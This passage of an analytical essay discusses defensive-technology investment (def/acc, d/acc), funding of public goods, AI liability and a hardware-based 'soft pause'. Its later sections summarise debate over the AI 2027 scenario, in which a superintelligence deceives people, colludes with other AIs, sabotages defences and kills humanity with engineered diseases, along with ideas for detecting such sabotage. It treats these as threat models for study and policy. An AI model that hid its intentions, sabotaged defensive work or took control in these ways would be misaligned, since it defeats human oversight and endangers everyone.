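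Clifford adds that def/acc is not only about military technology, but he clearly expects states to be customers. Buterin is much warier of this. In 2024 he described someone who starts building weapons because of the war in Ukraine and finds a year later that "something completely different is happening in Gaza", where the same technology may serve a cause the engineer did not choose. In the sequel he argues that if superintelligent AI causes a catastrophe, militaries are the most likely to be responsible, because they take frightening risks and make mistakes. He expects governments to exempt their own armed forces, and the companies that work closely with them, from any safety rules.

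Mutable Tactics, a company EF presented at an investor event, shows how hard it is to separate defensive technology from offensive technology. It makes AI for robots that work together and plans to start with defence customers. Before the event, it had beaten 75 teams to win a Danish-Ukrainian competition for stopping drones. Almost anyone would call stopping an incoming drone defence, but software that coordinates robots could also help them attack.

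*AI Safety & Entrepreneurship*, a guide on the online forum LessWrong, anticipated this kind of outcome. It lists autonomous weapons and medical diagnostic software among the products that def/acc founders might build, and warns that such products may do nothing to reduce the risk of human extinction.

Buterin's caution also has a drawback. He has himself pointed out that Ukraine, with hardly any navy, cheaply destroyed about a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Those attacks defended its coast, so an investor who refused every weapon that can attack would have refused some of the tools that protected a weaker country. His objection is strongest against the assumption that the buyer will stay on the right side, and Clifford's post contains no test for choosing among government customers.

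### Who pays for protection

Clifford quotes Buterin on the need for "active human intention" in choosing a direction, but leaves out the rest of the sentence, where Buterin warns that the formula "maximize profit" will not find the right direction automatically. Clifford may have cut the warning only for brevity, but it concerns the main difference between an essay about technology and a programme run by investors.

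The two positions are still compatible up to a point. EF deliberately chose defence as the theme and left customers and later investors to pick the winners within it. In the same 2023 essay, Buterin urged developers to "build profitable things" but to be much more selective about what they build. He objects more strongly to private ownership when a product would give its owner great power over other people. Brain-computer interfaces could read and alter thoughts, so he wants a security-focused open-source movement to lead their development, rather than secretive corporations and venture capital funds.

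The market works well for some defences. Asymmetric Security, a company in EF's portfolio, investigates cyberattacks using human analysts and AI agents. According to its job advertisement *Incident Response Lead, DFIR (UK)* (2026), its first agent is already handling cases of business email compromise under a six-figure contract. In these attacks, criminals take over or imitate a company's email account, often to redirect payments. Victims have a good reason to pay for help because they bear the loss. SecurityWeek reported in *Asymmetric Security Emerges From Stealth With $4.2 Million in Funding* that Asymmetric Security raised the money in a round with more willing investors than it needed. A def/acc programme makes less difference when investors are already this keen, because the company might well have found money without it.

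An open-source vaccine is a much harder case. Suppose one is worth $50 to each of 100 million people, or $5 billion in all. If its developer kept 2% of that, the average share that Nordhaus estimated for inventors, it would earn $100 million, enough to interest an investor. But if the developer publishes the instructions, any manufacturer can follow them, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of production. The developer may then keep almost nothing, which would leave EF's 8% stake in the company worth very little.

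Buterin calls things like this vaccine public goods, meaning they are valuable to very many people but have no natural business model. He argues in the sequel that d/acc will keep running into this problem, because avoiding central points of control rules out many of the usual ways to charge for a product. Some companies that Balvi funded do make money from open-source work, but Buterin says that in other cases important projects need continuing outside support. He also says that most of the leading projects in vaccines and brain-computer interfaces are currently proprietary.

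#### Paying for what nobody can sell

Buterin's best-known answer is quadratic funding, which Gitcoin Grants uses to divide a pool of donated money among projects. The organisers take the square root of each donation to a project, add up the roots and square the total. If 100 people give $1 each, the project is awarded $10,000, of which $100 comes from the donors and $9,900 from the pool. If one person gives $100, the project gets nothing from the pool. Organisers scale the awards down when the pool is too small. The formula favours projects with many donors, but two donors who collude and give enormous sums can take nearly the whole pool. Buterin's revised version limits the matching money for each pair of donors, so that someone who controls k accounts can extract at most an amount proportional to k².

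Even when cheating is limited, donors can judge projects badly. Buterin accepts the criticism that quadratic funding turns into a popularity contest, in which visible apps beat the obscure software they rely on. In his newer scheme, deep funding, jurors decide which of two projects contributed more to a given result, because people are bad at judging absolute value. In one study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. Each juror makes only a small sample of these comparisons. Competing AI models estimate the rest and are checked against the jurors' answers. Such schemes have mostly paid for software around Ethereum, which typically costs far less than testing a vaccine on tens of thousands of volunteers.

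Governments could fill more of the gap, and Clifford's interest in them as customers helps his case. Bingham's taskforce ordered Covid vaccines before regulators had approved any. A state could similarly promise to buy from a company that agreed to publish its recipe, so that investors would have a contract they could value even though the recipe was a public good. Clifford also had direct experience of public grants as founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a £1.4 billion British fund for ambitious research. ChronosDx, another company that EF presented to investors, has won two government grants for a chip that detects signs of disease in under 20 minutes. The chip somewhat resembles the pocket tester in Buterin's 2042 story, so EF's model does not exclude biology.

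#### The case for large companies

In *hacking away at p doom*, two EF interns, Prince and Josh, make the fullest argument for using startups anyway. They describe a 12-hour contest they organised with BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety. Each team had to build something that made AI safer and could grow large enough for venture capital. They reason that impact is magnitude times direction. They think AI safety researchers focus on direction and neglect magnitude, while startups can attract far more money and talent than donors can supply.

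The formula is useful, but it also shows the danger, because a large company heading in the wrong direction does more harm than a small one. The interns admit that keeping the profit motive in line with safety is "tough". Their requirement that projects suit venture capital also excludes some valuable work before anyone considers its direction. Entrepreneur First's event page, *AI Security Hackathon*, suggests projects that businesses would plausibly buy, including detecting voice fraud and isolating AI plug-ins from the rest of a computer.

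### After the 2024 cohort

EF seems to have run the def/acc programme only once. Microsoft invited people to register interest in future cohorts, but in 2026 Clifford's website refers to the programme in the past tense. He now describes its purpose as helping founders "make a future with powerful AI go well", which is narrower than his original list of threats. EF's general programme continues on almost the same terms. StartupIntros' *entrepreneurs first 2026* lists the spring 2026 terms as $125,000 for 8%, with an optional $125,000 through a second SAFE.

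The programme relied heavily on Clifford, who has since changed roles. He is now EF's non-executive chair and leads international affairs at Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable AI models. He resigned from ARIA in September 2026 after a member of parliament raised a possible conflict of interest (*Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, Times Higher Education, 2026).

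Others have kept using the name more loosely. In *Securing the Interface*, Moulange uses it to mean deliberately using advanced AI to improve safety and security, which a government department could do without founding a company. The organisers of a London *def/acc hackathon* asked for prototypes, including tools to screen orders for synthetic DNA and to measure which values AI systems pursue.

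## Whether building defences can replace slowing AI

Air filters and secure computers protect a country only once most of its buildings and networks have them, which takes years. If superintelligence arrives sooner, the defences will come too late. In *d/acc*, Buterin calls this the most compelling criticism of his 2023 essay. His critics in AI safety granted that his plan might work if strong AI were half a century away, but they expected AI to match humans in about three years and to become superintelligent in another three. People would then have to speed up the good and also "slow down the bad" through rules that might upset powerful people.

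Buterin conceded that he had offered little on this beyond "vague appeals" not to build risky forms of superintelligence. The objection has since become stronger. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Buterin says that people were dealing with chatbots in 2024, and that by 2026 AI was proving the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. He has only "medium confidence" in his views on what comes next.

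A reader of the 2023 essay raised a different objection, to Buterin's argument that the next version of a technology often repairs the harm caused by the last. Smog, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer did damage for years while people worked out what to do, but if the first serious failure of a superintelligent AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to build the next version. This objection holds however slowly AI develops. It rules out repairing the harm afterwards but not building defences beforehand, so it makes the shortage of time matter more.

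### What the 2023 polls showed

Buterin has never treated defence as a reason to rule out delay. While writing *My techno-optimism* (2023), he ran polls on three platforms about a technology too dangerous for everyone to have, asking whether people would rather let one group monopolise it or delay it by ten years. He named three possible monopolists, and respondents overwhelmingly chose delay every time.

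Polls on social media mostly reach the followers of whoever posts them, and Buterin's followers probably distrust central power more than most people do. The question also left out the option e/acc's supporters would choose, which is to let everyone have the technology. The polls are therefore better evidence that respondents feared a monopoly than that they wanted AI to slow down. The result surprised Buterin, who worried that many people were overlooking the benefits they would lose by waiting.

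### Liability and the soft pause

By January 2025 Buterin had more specific answers for a world where AI is very risky and perhaps five years away. He began with the faults of SB-1047, a failed California bill that would have required safety tests for models costing over $100 million to train. He thought the bill was tied too closely to the technology of the day. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million, and newer models were moving much of the cost from training to everyday use. Buterin did not share the common view that the bill threatened open-source AI.

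Buterin prefers legal liability, because a court can apply it to any technology that causes damage. He would start with users, because they decide what an AI does. Users who might have to pay for damage would want tools that follow their instructions closely, which he calls "mecha suits for the human mind", rather than AI that acts on its own. Since some users are poor or anonymous, he also accepts liability for deployers, who offer a model as a service, and for developers, who build it. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give laboratories and data centres a strong reason to buy better security, which would create customers for def/acc companies.

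Liability works badly for the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose only the $1 billion it is worth, so its expected loss is $10 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Buterin also admits that lawsuits do little to restrain armed forces.

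If Buterin became convinced that liability was too weak, he would support a soft pause, meaning the ability to cut the world's available computing power by about 90 to 99% for one to two years at a critical moment. Manufacturers would build a trusted chip into industrial AI hardware but not into consumer devices. The hardware would keep running only if three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, all provided signatures every week.

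The same signatures would unlock every machine, so the three bodies could only allow all of the hardware to run or none of it. A government could not easily keep its own army's data centres running while everyone else's were idle. Buterin would rather limit everyone equally than follow the plan of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wants the United States to race to a decisive lead and then make China accept limits.

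Buterin argues that the switch would do developers little harm until someone used it, and that inspectors could check the hardware at random. Cutting computing power tenfold or a hundredfold could decide whether people defeat a runaway AI. He also expects people to use the extra time well, since a year in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

The soft pause also has a timing problem. Suppose manufacturers put the lock in every new chip from today, and the world's stock of AI chips doubles each year. Chips without the lock would still make up half of the stock after one year and an eighth after three, so the three bodies could not cut computing power by 90% until partway through the fourth year. On the six-year timeline that Buterin's critics gave him, that leaves less than three years to begin installing the locks, and governments could easily spend that time negotiating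 the treaty. People who want the option of a soft pause therefore have to start preparing long before they know whether they will need it.

Buterin calls both measures "temporary stopgaps", because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do now. If the supercomputer is 100,000 times as powerful, chips and software together must improve tenfold every year to close that gap. At that rate, developers left with a tenth of their computing power would need about a year to recover, and those left with a hundredth would need about two. He wants people to spend that time building defences. The pause would do little good if they didn't, and if powerful AI is coming soon, many of the defences wouldn't be ready without the pause.

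### Whether defences could stop a hostile superintelligence

Buterin tested his defences against *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, published in April 2025 with the blogger Scott Alexander and others. In its worst ending, humanity goes extinct after American and Chinese companies race each other and an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world. In mid-2030 the AI secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen engineered diseases, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin published a response in July, and Kokotajlo (2025) reposted it with his own comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

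Buterin objects that in the scenario, one AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though there are cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories, the second strongest should be able to put filters and sensors in buildings.

Buterin's case for defences against disease depends heavily on his estimates of how well each would work. He estimates that cleaner air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, telling people immediately that they are infected by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, enough to stop even measles, which each patient passes to roughly 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune. But in 2024 he had guessed that filters might only halve transmission or do somewhat better. With a factor of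 2 for air, the total falls to 9, and measles would keep spreading. An engineered disease could be worse than measles. Buterin hopes that a good chance of failing would deter an AI from attacking, but he does not promise that humans would win if it did.

Buterin makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. He still expects bug-finding AI to favour developers eventually, though an attacker who was the only one to have it could do great damage at first. He acknowledges that he is more optimistic about computer security than most experts. He expects people facing a super-persuasive AI to have their own loyal AI advisers, only slightly less intelligent than it. Politicians and officials could get such advisers first, since their decisions matter most.

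Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, replied that the particular weapon hardly matters, because a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any human could. He also pointed out that in the scenario, AIs would develop all the defences, and the best AIs would be working together against humanity. They could fail to invent whatever would stop them, or supply a version that doesn't work. Having more AI companies might not help, because they would all train their models on similar data by similar methods.

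Tom Davidson, another commenter, thought people could catch this kind of sabotage. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and have human experts draw up a separate list. If the AI missed an excellent idea, that would be evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo answered that organisations neglect good ideas all the time for innocent reasons, so the staff would never agree that an omission proved bad intent.

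They also disagreed about how far behind the defenders could safely fall. Kokotajlo feared that a trustworthy AI six months behind a hostile one would lose, and that companies would fall more than three months behind by taking the time to make their AI safe. Davidson thought six months would matter little, since an AI would need years to build the factories and robots for a takeover. Buterin described a case that favours Kokotajlo when he told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that whoever first made a sudden leap, such as a hundredfold gain in computing power, could use it to find all the other improvements before anyone else.

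Demski's argument is very strong against defences that people haven't invented by the time a hostile AI takes charge. It is weaker against filters already installed in buildings and software already proved secure, because these don't depend on the AI's honesty. A clever enough AI might still get round them, but they make an attack harder, and they are more likely to be in place if superintelligence comes late.

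Buterin agrees about timing. He writes in his response that "Slowing down superintelligent AI is still good", and that its arrival in ten years would be safer than in three, and in thirty safer still. He favours a treaty on the most advanced hardware, provided that armed forces cannot exempt themselves. Some of the technology for securing computers would also help inspectors verify such a treaty.

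### Whether defence is "close to a free lunch"

Clifford says less about timing. His "free lunch" claim is true only if defences cost little, arrive in time, are hard to misuse and take nothing away from other ways of reducing the risk.

Giving a defence to everyone is rarely cheap, even when inventing it is. Filtering the air in every school and office could cost far less than a pandemic, but somebody has to pay for it in years without one. Buterin's proposal to make equipment owners liable suggests that he doesn't expect them to buy enough protection without legal pressure.

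Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, doubts that defences will arrive in time. Commenting on Buterin's response, he asked where people could find an AI to talk them out of the delusions that chatbots had encouraged, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that even after Covid, governments had not shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous. The chatbot example supports him, because companies had the opportunity to prepare. The virus example also counts against relying on regulation, because governments never imposed the restrictions. Both examples suggest that people neglect prevention until somebody makes it their job, which supports having a programme like Clifford's but not relying on it alone.

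The risk of misuse depends on the kind of defence. Buterin warns that a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and turn it against the people it was meant to protect. He therefore wants to "armor the sheep" more and "hunt down all the wolves" less. Kokotajlo would also prefer armour, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they cannot put everyone in body armour. Clifford's definition of def/acc covers both approaches, but his claim fits air filters and secure software much better than surveillance or missile defence.

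Building defences could also draw effort away from regulation. A government that has funded defences may feel less need to restrict AI, and AI companies could cite new defences when they lobby against regulation. But defence and regulation can also support each other, though only if people keep working on both. Clifford helped to set up the AI Safety Institute before he started def/acc, and Buterin's liability rules would increase demand for defensive products.

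"Close to a free lunch" fairly describes the best defences, whose benefits would far exceed their cost, but they could still provide too little protection. Clifford gives both supporters and opponents of a pause a good reason to build defences. He does not show, or claim, that defences would be enough without a pause.

### Proposals to slow AI in 2026

According to Coinlive, Buterin said in his March 2026 debate with Verdon on a16z crypto that he doesn't oppose human-level AI but thinks it would be safer in eight years than in four. He argued that computing power alone cannot speed up approaches that involve people and respect their circumstances. This is a large part of the case for delay, because faster computers can help design a vaccine sooner but don't by themselves make people willing to take it.

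Kokotajlo and five co-authors at the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, have since proposed a much longer delay. They want to put off superintelligence until 2040 through a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China, Axios' *First look* reports. Companies in several countries would keep developing AI slowly and would publish everything except the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Kokotajlo says the delay would give society more time to prepare, which is close to Buterin's own reasoning. Spreading development across countries would also address part of Buterin's fear of a single controller.

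The main difficulty is keeping such an agreement in force for so long. If it had a 95% chance of surviving any given year, it would have about a 90% chance of lasting two years (0.95^2) but only about a 49% chance of lasting fourteen (0.95^14). Buterin's soft pause would not need to last nearly as long, though it would also provide far less time. AI Futures acknowledges that governments may ignore its advice, but says it should still recommend what would be good.

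In September Dario Amodei called on the leading companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, where Clifford now works. Goertzel (2026) recounts in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed the call, that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously, and that the White House pushed back. Companies can slow down without waiting for a treaty or new chips, but any of them can speed up again whenever a rival gets ahead. Buterin's hardware lock is meant to prevent that.

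In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) argues that governments should ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". This directly challenges the soft pause, which the three bodies would use only after warning signs appeared. If an AI could hide its intentions until it was ready to act, there might be no such signs. A ban avoids that danger, but it gives up the benefits of superintelligence even if the danger never existed.

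Some people worried about AI reach the opposite conclusion and want the more careful companies to go faster. Scott Alexander wrote an essay against "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), the idea that worried employees should quit their AI companies and alert the public. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but wants to keep Plan C as a fallback. In Plan C, safety-minded companies would build as large a lead as possible, pause together just before AI became truly dangerous, and use the lead to make one system safe. They would release it at the last moment before their rivals caught up.

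Buterin objects that Plan C amounts to the same thing as a nationalist race, because in both cases people accelerate assuming they are the good guys. He judges a strategy by what would happen if everyone followed it. If several companies each believed they were the responsible one, they would all race for a lead only one could have. His test is a good reason to distrust Plan C, but it doesn't settle what a careful company should do if its rivals refuse to slow down. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), his alternative combines publicly available models with distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. Public models would give defenders better tools, but nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, so a later pause would have to act on the hardware that runs it.

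Some opponents of a pause are not accelerationists. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, argues that even people who care only about preventing catastrophe should oppose one, because the versions governments are most likely to adopt would set safety back. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replies that Leicht mostly asserts this and concedes that a government could enact a pause. His distinction between a pause in theory and the one politicians would pass is still useful. For example, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on data centres. If it applied only in the United States, it would limit new computing power there and leave existing machines running, whereas Buterin's soft pause would stop most industrial AI hardware everywhere.

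Accelerationists reject all of these plans. In a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), the firm's co-founder Ben Horowitz recalls telling a Biden administration official that regulating AI means regulating mathematics. That is a reasonable objection to rules about which algorithms people may write, but a lock on industrial chips leaves everyone free to do the mathematics. Verdon's objection that countries would cheat in secret is more serious. Buterin's soft pause partly answers it by leaving consumer devices alone, so inspectors would have far fewer machines to find, but this does not help if a government builds its own chips without the lock and hides them.
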